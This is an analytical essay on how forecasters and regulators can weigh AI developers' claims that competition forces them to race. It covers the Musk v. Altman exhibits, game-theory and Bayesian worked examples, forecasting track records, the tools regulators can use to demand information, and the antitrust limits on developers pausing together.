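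### Private messages in Musk v. Altman

Developers have less reason to posture in private messages, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made many such messages public. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. His case, which went to trial in April 2026, is largely about whether OpenAI abandoned its nonprofit mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that what Musk really cared about was winning the AI race with Google. Savitt's claim also needs checking, because he wanted jurors to doubt that Musk had ever valued the nonprofit.

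The exhibits partly support Musk. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a December 2016 email in which he told colleagues at Neuralink, another of his companies, that DeepMind was "moving very fast". He worried that OpenAI wasn't on a path to catch up, and thought making it a nonprofit might have been a mistake because there was less urgency. He gained little by persuading people at Neuralink of this, so the email is good evidence that he believed it.

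His later messages to OpenAI's leaders are harder to interpret. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and suggested greatly expanding OpenAI, AI work at his car company Tesla, or both. By then he had spent months negotiating for control of OpenAI. In September 2017 he had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control", and a proposed division of shares gave him 51.2%. The race was an argument for the changes he wanted, so he had a reason to overstate it even in private.

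OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship". But they answered that this made it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator instead. So OpenAI's leaders did fear Google, but that fear didn't determine their decisions.

Money also mattered. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, replied to Musk in 2018 that OpenAI was burning cash and couldn't raise enough to compete seriously with Google. He thought becoming a for-profit company might bring in more investment. The race and the need for money can't be separated here, because OpenAI needed so much money partly to keep up with Google.

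The exhibits also include a July 2017 message in which Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". That same year, Altman told intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". But Musk's fear was theft, which China could attempt without a crash program of its own. He thought it might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and eventually a government project.

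Lawyers for the two sides chose these exhibits to win a case, and the messages are many years old. They show that the founders were thinking about rivals when OpenAI was small, but they can't show whether OpenAI would slow down now that it has far more customers and investors to satisfy.

### What former employees can add

Former employees may know why a company made a decision, but they don't always agree. Felstead quotes two who left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had led its alignment work, said in 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Steven Adler, a safety researcher who announced his departure in January 2025, wrote that even a lab that wants to be responsible faces others that can cut corners to catch up, and that "this pushes all to speed up".

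Adler's account supports the race claim directly. Leike's is consistent with it, but equally consistent with a company that wanted to sell products and would have neglected safety even without competition. Neither statement identifies a decision that would have gone differently if rivals had been slower. A regulator interviewing former staff should therefore ask for a specific example, including which test the company shortened, who ordered it, and whether anyone mentioned a rival's launch at the time. David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, would be a natural person to ask, since his public complaint about its "broken" culture could refer to race pressure or to neglect that had nothing to do with rivals.

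### When the pressure eases

If competition is what keeps a developer from slowing down, we would expect the developer to be more cautious when it is well ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, although it could presumably have sold it widely. That fits the prediction, but Anthropic may have had other reasons. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, so Anthropic may have feared being blamed for attacks, and it may not have had enough chips to serve everyone. It also kept training new models, so it held back a product without slowing its research.

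OpenAI's partial two-week pause in August 2026 and its eleven-day pause from late September, both discussed above, are also a small test of what happens when one developer slows down. If a developer that pauses alone quickly falls behind, OpenAI's rivals should have gained on it.

No published measurement shows that they did, but none could have detected a gain this small. On Epoch's index, the frontier had been rising by about 1.5 points a month. Eleven days of lost progress would be about half a point, or about one point if the frontier now moves twice as fast. Even if the August pause counts as a complete stop, the two together total only 25 days, or 1.2 points at the slower rate. If the index can be wrong by 3 points, a pause would have to last about two months at that rate for the loss to equal the error.

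Commercial figures don't help much either. OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat between October and the end of November, but this is weak evidence that the pause hurt sales. OpenAI had stopped training models but was still selling them, so its customers had no immediate reason to leave. Any loss would come later, if its next models were late, and by then many other things would have affected its sales.

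The pauses also test OpenAI's rivals, who say they would slow down if others did. There is no public sign that Google or Anthropic stopped training in response, although Amodei called for coordinated pacing that September. This counts only slightly against them, because OpenAI had stopped to deal with security failures and planned to resume, and it isn't clear how much its competitors knew during the September pause. A developer could sincerely intend to match a lasting slowdown by all its rivals without stopping for eleven days of repairs by one of them.

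A longer delay gives a bit more information. Anthropic held back the first Claude for more than six months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Claude still had only a tiny share of the American chatbot market at the end of 2024, so the delay may have set Anthropic back a great deal. Yet by 2026 Anthropic was a leading developer doing safety research at the frontier, a position it now says a developer would lose by pausing alone. This is only one case, from a time when models were much cheaper to train, and Anthropic delayed a product while continuing its research. Still, it's the best evidence available that a developer can survive months of restraint.

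### How talk of a race can start one

A developer may be telling the truth when it says that rivals force it to race, and its rivals may be racing only because they think *it* will. Suppose two developers each decide whether to hold back or race. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is how well developer A does, and the second is how well B does:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
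| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing, so it holds back. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it races. The same is true for B. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, or *equilibria*, because neither developer can do better by changing course alone. Both developers prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second.

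A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, A can expect 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If A's initial estimate is 75%, it expects 3 from holding back and 2.75 from racing, so it holds back. If B's chief executive then gives a speech about winning the race and A's estimate falls to 60%, A expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. B sees this and races too, and each can then cite the other's racing as proof that it was right to race.

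Restraint is harder to sustain with more developers. If A has four rivals, each 90% likely to hold back independently of the others, the chance that all four hold back is about 66%, just under two-thirds. If a single racing rival is enough to cancel the benefits of holding back, A will race even though it expects each of them to hold back.

The prisoner's dilemma, which Axios uses as a comparison, is a different game from the one in the table. If racing while the other holds back were worth 5 instead of 3, each developer would do better by racing whatever the other did. "We would slow down if others did" would then be false, because a developer whose rivals slowed down would keep racing. It would slow down only if a law or an enforceable agreement bound it too. A developer that makes the claim implies that its payoffs look like the ones in the table. An official can ask the developer whether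 it would hold back once it had good evidence that its rivals were doing so, or only once the law required it to.

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) applies the self-fulfilling argument to China. American developers talk about a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage to win support in Washington, but Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders believe that falling behind means permanent subjugation, they have a strong reason to catch up or to stop the United States from gaining that advantage. Americans would then cite China's efforts as a reason to go faster. Werner grants that raising the alarm would make sense if Beijing were fully committed and Washington were lagging, but she didn't think that was the situation in 2024.

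American executives' statements could plausibly lead China to spend more, but her evidence doesn't isolate their effect. She points to a $47.5 billion Chinese chip fund announced in May 2024, the third such fund in ten years. China may have set it up in response to American export controls, or because it wanted a chip industry anyway. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese officials cited the executives' statements when arguing for more spending.

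Developers might escape the worse equilibrium by talking to each other and showing that they are holding back. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law discourages this, because a court could treat an agreement to pause as an illegal agreement to restrict output. He suggests that this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only models they had already released when they tested each other's models in 2025. If he is right, some of what developers blame on the race is due to legal uncertainty. Clear guidance from the antitrust authorities would then make a joint slowdown more likely, even if the race stayed just as close.

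## Turning the evidence into a probability

A forecaster may have several pieces of evidence about a claim, some from the speaker and some from outsiders. Putting numbers on each piece lets her combine them consistently and lets a colleague who disagrees point to the number that seems wrong. The inputs in the two worked examples below are illustrative.

### A yes-or-no claim

Suppose a developer argues against a safety rule by claiming that if it slowed down, a particular rival would overtake it within six months. Before hearing the argument, a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the claim is true. She expects the developer to make the claim 90% of the time if it's true and 60% of the time if it's false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. She converts her 30% into odds of about 0.43, multiplies by 1.5 to get 0.64, and divides 0.64 by 1.64 to get a new probability of about 39%.

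| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any statement | – | 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43 | 30% |
| First developer's statement | 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5 | 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64 | 39% |
| Second developer's statement | 0.88 ÷ 0.80 = 1.1 | 0.64 × 1.1 = 0.71 | 41% |
| Outside test | 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4 | 0.71 × 4 = 2.83 | 74% |

The second developer also opposes the rule and makes the same claim about the same rival. If the forecaster counted this as independent evidence, she would multiply her odds by 1.5 again and reach 49%. But if the claim is false, whatever led the first developer to make it probably applies to the second too. Having heard the first, she expects the second to agree 88% of the time if the claim is true and 80% if it's false, so her probability rises only to 41%.

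The outside test is much stronger evidence. Suppose she learns that an evaluator with no stake in the rule has tested the rival's unreleased model and found it almost as good as the developer's. She thinks this result is 80% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it isn't, so her estimate rises to 74%. If she had ignored both developers, the test alone would have raised her estimate from 30% to 63%.

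### When the statement hurts the speaker

A *statement against interest* harms the speaker's position if the audience believes it. Suppose the first developer had conceded that it could slow down for six months without being overtaken. The forecaster thinks there's a 20% chance the developer would admit this if the rival wasn't a threat, and a 2% chance if the rival was. The ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 0.1. Her estimate that the rival is a threat therefore falls from 30% to 4%, a change of 26 points, compared with nine for the self-serving claim.

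She has to check that the statement hurts the speaker with the audience the speaker cares about. A company about to sell shares, for example, might be glad to say that no rival could catch it.

A developer can also concede a weakness but understate it. DeepSeek wrote that its V4 model trailed the frontier by three to six months, though its customers and investors would have preferred to hear that it had caught up. The admission was therefore good evidence that V4 was behind, but weaker evidence of how far behind it was. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports the admission and adds that the gap felt larger to its writers.

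### A claim about a quantity

Suppose a developer that wants tighter export controls says a Chinese rival is three months behind. The forecaster's starting estimate is eight months, with a standard deviation of four months, so she is about two-thirds sure that the lag is between four and twelve months. Her best guess is that the developer understates the lag by three months, with a standard deviation of three months. Even an honest developer would make mistakes about a rival, so she also allows for random error, or noise, with a standard deviation of two months.

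If all these uncertainties follow the usual bell curve, the calculation has four steps:

1. Correct for the expected understatement: 3 + 3 = 6 months.
2. Add the squares of the two uncertainties about the statement: 3² + 2² = 13.
3. Find how much weight the statement deserves against her starting estimate: 4² ÷ (4² + 13) = 16 ÷ 29 = 0.55.
4. Move that fraction of the way from the starting estimate to the corrected figure: 8 + 0.55 × (6 − 8) = 6.9 months.

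The standard deviation of the new estimate is √(16 × 13 ÷ 29), or 2.7 months.

If she had taken the developer's claim at face value and allowed only for noise, the weight would have been 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 0.8, and the estimate 8 + 0.8 × (3 − 8), or 4.0 months. The difference matters if a decision depends on a threshold, such as six months. The chance that the lag is shorter than that is 37% under her own estimate and 87% under the face-value one.

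Suppose the developer repeats its claim every month, using new data each time. The noise averages out, but the bias doesn't, because it's the same every time. Even endless repetition would lower the 13 in step 2 only to 9, which would raise the weight to 16 ÷ 25, or 0.64, and move the estimate to 6.7 months. She would learn more by finding out exactly how the developer slants its figures. If she knew that it always understated the lag by three months, a single statement would get a weight of 0.8.

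The same limit applies to many developers who share a bias. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with correlated errors are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* sources are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *r*, the group is worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent sources. In this example the shared bias accounts for 9 of the 13 units of squared error, so *r* is 0.69. Two developers are then worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred about 1.4.

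In practice the forecaster has to guess the correlation. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that people can improve their guesses by estimating it in several ways and averaging the results.

### Where the inputs can come from

Independent measurements are the best source for the starting estimate. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months, which would support a starting estimate close to the eight months used here.

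But these estimates go out of date quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials and executives had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Kimi did much worse on finding and exploiting security flaws, according to The Decoder, which also cites an earlier British government estimate that open models were four to seven months behind. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the Chinese lag at up to nine months. A forecaster who estimated an eight-month lag in May might have looked badly wrong in July and about right again by December. She should date her starting estimate and widen its range after a surprising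 release.

She can estimate the bias by comparing a developer's past statements with later measurements, as CAISI (2026) did for DeepSeek V4. V4 was about two months behind American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's own tests. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks therefore understated the lag by about six months. Its written estimate of three to six months was closer to CAISI's figure.

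Part of that gap may have a cause other than DeepSeek picking flattering tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on the private benchmarks and four to six months on the public ones. Even a developer that reported every public score might therefore understate its lag by about four months.

An expected understatement of three months, give or take three, roughly fits this evidence. But DeepSeek was describing itself, and an American developer describing a Chinese rival has different motives and knows less about the model.

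When the inputs are this uncertain, the forecaster should vary them one at a time:

| Input changed | Estimated lag | Chance that it is under six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 37% |
| Starting estimate of 5 months, not 8 | 5.6 months | 57% |
| Expected understatement of 1 month, not 3 | 5.8 months | 53% |
| Expected understatement of 5 months, not 3 | 8.0 months | 23% |
| Uncertainty about the bias of 1 month, not 3 | 6.5 months | 40% |
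| Uncertainty about the bias of 6 months, not 3 | 7.4 months | 34% |

The starting estimate and the expected bias affect the result most here, so those are the inputs to research further. The yes-or-no example is just as sensitive to the forecaster's starting probability. If she had started at 15% instead of 30%, she would have reached 54% after the same three pieces of evidence. If she had started at 45%, she would have reached 84%.

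### How well interested parties forecast

Most AI developers haven't made enough checkable claims for anyone to estimate their bias well, so a forecaster may have to use estimates from other industries. Managers who predict their company's earnings are a fairly good comparison because, like AI developers, they know more than outsiders and want to influence them.

Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, studied 6,813 quarterly forecasts by American chief executives between 2002 and 2010. Most executives forecast too low, which makes it easier to beat expectations later. In the researchers' example, one manager always forecasts three cents a share too low, while another is one cent too low half the time and one cent too high the other half. The first manager's forecasts are less accurate but more useful, because an investor can add three cents and get the exact figure.

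Investors seem to understand this. Forecasts moved share prices and analysts' estimates more when the manager's past errors had been consistent, and consistency had roughly two to five times the effect of accuracy. This is evidence about what persuades investors, not about who is right, but it suggests that people with money at stake can learn to correct for a steady bias. Small investors were worse at this than professionals.

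Managers' inside knowledge has limits too. In *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012) found that managers forecast earnings better than outside analysts when the result depended on decisions inside the company, for instance when the company had unusually large inventories or was losing money. Analysts did better when earnings followed the wider economy. Neither group was better at judging the industry. If AI is similar, a developer's account of its own testing schedule should get more weight than its account of where the field is going.

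Outside scrutiny may make insiders more careful. *The Effect of Macro Information Environment Change* compared 2,437 managers' forecasts from the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. Over that period, analysts got much better, investors relied on them more, and managers' forecasts became more precise and accurate. Many other things also changed, so better analysts may not have been the cause.

Analysts can have conflicts of interest of their own. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found in 1999 that newly listed shares did worse when recommended by analysts at the bank that had sold them to the public than when recommended by other analysts. This bias is harder to measure from errors in earnings forecasts. *Do Analysts Sacrifice Forecast Accuracy for Informativeness?* points out that managers can adjust the earnings they report, so an analyst whose forecast misses the reported figure may still have told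 clients more about the company's real value than one whose forecast matched it.

Drug trials provide the clearest measure of how much a funder's interest can affect published evidence. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

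On average, drugs looked 49% more effective when their makers sponsored the trial, with an effect of 0.52 rather than 0.35 on Oostrom's standardized scale. Most of the difference came from companies not publishing trials that went badly. The difference shrank after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

There's no reason to expect the same 49% in AI, but bias can arise in the same way. Each published trial could be honest while the whole set was misleading, and the same can happen when a developer picks which benchmark scores to report. CAISI guarded against this by committing to its set of tests before it saw DeepSeek's results, which is much like registering a drug trial.

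### The record in AI

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) checked the forecast a little over seven months later. Redwood, an AI safety research group, generously took Amodei to mean only code at Anthropic. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects, though some teams had reached 90%. By then, Amodei had said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before adding that this applied to many teams but not uniformly.

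By January 2026, the forecast seemed to be coming true, but late. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Cherny has an interest in saying so, and he may have counted code differently from Redwood. But his statement came ten months after the forecast, and Redwood had expected the change to take nine to fifteen months.

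OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and then announced it had succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the company's definition, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement counts in OpenAI's favor, but less than it would if someone else had judged the result.

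People outside the developers have also overestimated AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as the group had predicted. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, found that most of the predictions it checked had overestimated progress, though it noted that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make such predictions. But a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for 2025 that were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI revenue.

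A developer's forecast may be too optimistic for reasons other than the developer's interests. Comparing its errors with those that outsiders made about the same question at the same time gives an estimate of the bias those interests cause. If developers expected something in six months, outsiders expected it in nine, and it took twelve, only three of the developers' six months of error could be due to their interests.

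### Mistakes in discounting

A forecaster can discount a statement twice without noticing. In the quantity example, suppose an adviser corrects the developer's three months to six before passing the figure on. The forecaster, not knowing this, adds another three months and gets nine. Her estimate then becomes 8 + 0.55 × (9 − 8), or 8.6 months, so she thinks the rival is further away than she did before hearing the claim that it was close. She also discounts twice in the yes-or-no example if she uses a ratio of 1.5, which already allows for the speaker's motive, and then lowers the resulting probability because "they would say that".

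If hearing a claim would raise a forecaster's estimate, not hearing it has to lower it. The forecaster started at 30%. The first developer was 90% likely to make its claim if it was true and 60% likely if it was false, so she had a 69% chance of hearing it. She moves up to 39% if she hears it and down to about 10% if she doesn't, because the average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal her original 30% (0.69 × 39% + 0.31 × 10%). Some skeptics break this rule by treating a denial as confirmation. If a developer says a rival would overtake it, they conclude that there is a race, and if it says the opposite, they conclude that it's hiding one. Anyone whose estimate would go up whatever the developer said should already have had a higher estimate.

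People also make excuses for speakers they like. Someone who worries about AI risk may give Anthropic's claims about China a ratio of 3 and Nvidia's claims about chip exports a ratio of 1, though both companies profit from being believed. One remedy is to remove the speaker's name and choose the ratio from a description of their interests and knowledge. Redwood avoided this mistake when it criticized Amodei. It shares many of his worries about AI but concluded that his off-the-cuff remarks deserve little trust unless something more official and precise supports them.

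The opposite mistake is to ignore what insiders know. Redwood still believes specific, precise claims in Anthropic's *system cards*, the technical reports that developers publish with new models, because more people check them. Similarly, Trueman notes in *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy of Management and Analyst Earnings* that studies commonly find managers' earnings forecasts at least as accurate as those analysts issue afterward. But inside knowledge reduces only the noise in a developer's statement, not the forecaster's uncertainty about the developer's bias. In the quantity example, a developer that knew its rival's lag exactly would therefore still get a weight of only 0.64.

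### Keeping a log of claims

A forecaster can replace some of these guesses with data if she writes claims down when she hears them and scores them later. Here is how she might have recorded Amodei's forecast about code, with an invented figure for her own probability:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker, date and venue | Dario Amodei, March 2025, a public event at the Council on Foreign Relations |
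| Exact words | "we'll be there in three to six months" |
| Restated claim | By the end of September 2025, AI writes at least 90% of the lines of code merged at Anthropic |
| Speaker's interest | Anthropic sells coding models and gains if people expect fast progress |
| Speaker's implied probability | 65%, by Redwood's interpretation |
| Forecaster's probability | 20% |
| Who decides, and how | An outsider with access to Anthropic's records; otherwise the best published estimate |
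| Result | Missed; about 50% in the autumn, by Redwood's estimate |
| How late | Perhaps four months, if Cherny's statement is right |

To score a yes-or-no claim, she can use the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Amodei scores 0.65², or 0.42, and she scores 0.20², or 0.04. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. One result is weak evidence about either of them, since events with a 65% chance fail to happen about a third of the time.

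She should fill in the probabilities and the rule for deciding the result before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise she and the speaker can both argue later about what counts as code. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, publicly grades its own forecasts. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Publishing the misses is admirable, but a 48% success rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because anyone can raise their rate by making safer predictions.

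The log should also include dull claims that will probably come true, because a log made up entirely of claims that sounded absurd at the time would make any developer look unreliable. Daring Fireball, for example, put Amodei's forecast in the calendar expecting it to be good for a laugh. A year later, its *Claim Chowder* (2026) gave the forecast a fairly mild verdict.

For claims about quantities, she should record the size and direction of each error. Suppose later measurements show that a developer's five past claims understated rivals' lags by 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 months. The average understatement is 3 months, and the squared standard deviation is 5. She adds 5 ÷ 5, or 1, because an average of only five claims is uncertain. The total of 6 replaces the 13 in step 2 of the earlier calculation, so the developer's next claim gets a weight of 16 ÷ 22, or 0.73, instead of 0.55. If the developer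 again claims a lag of three months, her estimate is 6.5 months.

This works only if the next claim resembles the earlier ones. If the five claims came from technical reports and the sixth comes from a lobbyist a week before a vote on export controls, she should go back to a number closer to 13.

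## What a regulator should require before acting on a claim

A regulator has to grant or refuse what the developer is asking for, whereas a forecaster only has to estimate a probability. The regulator can also order the developer to hand over its records, and a developer that expects such an order has less reason to exaggerate.

### How sure she needs to be

Suppose a developer asks for an exemption from a safety rule, claiming that a rival would otherwise overtake it. The regulator could err by granting the exemption when the claim is false or by refusing it when the claim is true. Say the first mistake would do 2 units of harm to the public and the second would do 1. If the claim is true with probability *p*, the expected harm is 2(1 − *p*) from granting and *p* from refusing. These are equal when *p* is two-thirds, so she should grant the exemption only if she thinks the claim is more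 than two-thirds likely to be true. In general, the threshold is the harm from a wrong grant divided by the sum of the two harms.

The forecaster in the earlier yes-or-no example reached 41% after hearing two developers and 74% after an outside test. A regulator with a 67% threshold should therefore refuse a request if she has only the developers' claims, and grant it if an outside test gives the same result as in the example.

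If a wrong refusal would cost $100 million, refusing at 41% has an expected cost of $41 million. If the regulator orders the test first and follows the result, the expected cost falls to about $32 million. She should therefore be willing to spend nearly $10 million on the test, including the cost of the delay.

An expiry date can lower the threshold. If limiting the exemption to a year halves the harm from a wrong grant, a wrong grant and a wrong refusal each do 1 unit of harm, and the threshold falls to 50%. But a temporary exemption may also do less good when the claim is true. If it brings only three-quarters of the benefit, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1.75, or about 57%.

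Expiry dates work only for decisions that officials can reverse. A permission to hold meetings can lapse without much trouble, but if an exemption lets a developer release an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies a year later.

The regulator can also grant a concession on the condition that the developer pays a penalty if its claim proves false. Suppose an exemption is worth $100 million to a developer, which must pay $150 million if an independent test a year later shows that its claim was false. A developer that is 90% sure of its claim expects to gain $85 million and accepts. One that is only 20% sure expects to lose $20 million and should decline. Accepting the offer is a costly signal of confidence in the claim, but only if the test is hard to manipulate and the developer can't get the same exemption elsewhere on easier terms.

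A regulator should also check any estimate of the harm a wrong decision would do. A developer that can't convince her that its claim is more probable may try to lower the probability she requires before acting, by telling her that a wrong refusal would hand the future to China. That claim also comes from an interested party, and she should discount it as much as the first.

### Making a claim checkable

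| Tool | What it makes checkable | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory information order | Contracts, costs and lost customers, in one format for every company | It is slow, and officials usually can't publish trade secrets |
| Demand for documents | What staff wrote when they made a decision | Staff may have learned careful wording, and legal advice stays confidential |
| Sworn testimony | Who made a decision, and why | Witnesses forget, and a sincere opinion isn't perjury |
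| Audit | Figures such as revenue, computing power and days of testing | The company often chooses and pays the auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models and daily practice | Access often depends on the company's consent |
| Whistleblower protection | Facts that the company left out | Staff may know little about rivals |
| Separate questions to rivals | Whether the companies' accounts agree | Rivals may share a bias |

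The FTC used the first of these tools on AI in January 2024, when it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand written answers from companies even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The staff report, published a year later, described contract terms that outsiders had mostly been guessing at. For instance, cloud companies had gained rights to share in developers' revenue, and developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, a law firm's briefing, treats the report as an early guide to how the current FTC will approach AI.

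Those terms matter for claims about market structure, because a developer that depends on a large company for money and computing power may compete with that company less fiercely than it suggests. But the study took a year, which is a long time in AI. The FTC also normally needs White House approval to send the same questions to ten or more companies, so such studies tend to cover only a few.

The penalty for a false answer has to outweigh what a developer could gain by lying. If a false claim would win a developer $200 million and the chance of getting caught is 25%, the fine must exceed $800 million. If the law caps the fine at $500 million, the regulator has to raise the chance of catching a lie above 40%, which she can do with audits and whistleblowers.

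Staff who report a false statement about competition can already get some protection if investors relied on it. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and bars companies from stopping staff from reporting to it. Anthropic's staff can use this program if they think the company's prospectus misdescribed its rivals.

A regulator who questions several developers should ask them the same questions, privately and at the same time. She might ask each one which rival launch changed its plans this year, by how many days, and what it had planned before. If one developer says a launch by Google made it cut ten days of testing, its own schedule should show the cut soon after it learned of the launch. She has to keep the answers confidential, or she could end up helping the companies coordinate.

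### What authorities can demand today

In the United States, the FTC and the Justice Department can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony when they investigate a merger or a possible antitrust violation. Their powers over safety claims are weaker. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing for the most serious risks. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk from its models. That law would usually not cover a claim about how close a rival is.

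The European Commission can demand information in antitrust cases and in inquiries into a whole industry. It can fine a company up to 1% of its annual revenue for a misleading answer. Since August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which let it demand technical documents and run its own tests on a model. Those documents must include the amount of computing power used in training, so for models sold in Europe, the Commission could check a claim like Kaplan's about Claude.

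The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for withholding information or giving false answers. Under a law in force since January 2025, it can also make a company run a test or change its usual conduct to produce information, but only if it has designated the company as powerful in a particular digital activity or opened an investigation into whether to do so. It could use that power to order an experiment on switching, like List's in the Meta case, instead of relying on a study the company chose. In October 2025 it designated Google in search but left out the Gemini assistant. The UK's AI Security Institute has no comparable legal power to make developers cooperate.

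Three proposals in Congress would expand US regulators' powers, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), though none is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, so access would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill. These powers would be most useful for testing claims about a developer's own models. To test claims about the market, a competition authority would still need sales records and contracts.

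### The request for an antitrust waiver

In 2026 several developers told the government that competition law was an obstacle to slowing down together. The claim matters because they use it to help explain why they keep racing, and because they want something from the government if it accepts the claim.

Anthropic's request has grown. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that in 2024 the company asked a federal agency only for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allowed. In an essay in the first half of 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Then on September 12, Amodei wrote that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He added that officials wouldn't need to take part, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic,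 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Altman's answer doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, who wrote only that "some forms" of coordination were legally difficult. The work Altman wanted to begin may have been of an easier kind. But if three leading developers could cooperate for weeks without a waiver, the law can't be blocking all cooperation on safety. An official should therefore reject the broad version of the claim and ask which forms of cooperation the developers mean.

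### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a pact to stop developing models could be illegal per se, because it is an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce.

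How much legal risk developers face depends on what they do together:

| Conduct | Likely position under US antitrust law | Would a waiver help? |
|---|---|---|
| One developer slows down alone | Lawful, since there is no agreement | No |
| Developers jointly ask for a new law | Protected as lobbying | No |
| They share safety methods and reports of accidents | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason | A little |
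| They share plans for unreleased models | Riskier, since the plans could help them compete less | Yes |
| Each hires the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but untested | Yes |
| They sign a pact to pause together | Courts might condemn it *per se* | Yes |
| They all obey a law that requires a pause | Lawful | No |

Felstead points out that a pause works better if developers make firm commitments, notify each other, verify compliance and punish defectors. Each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A pact loose enough to be legally safe might therefore not change anyone's behavior.

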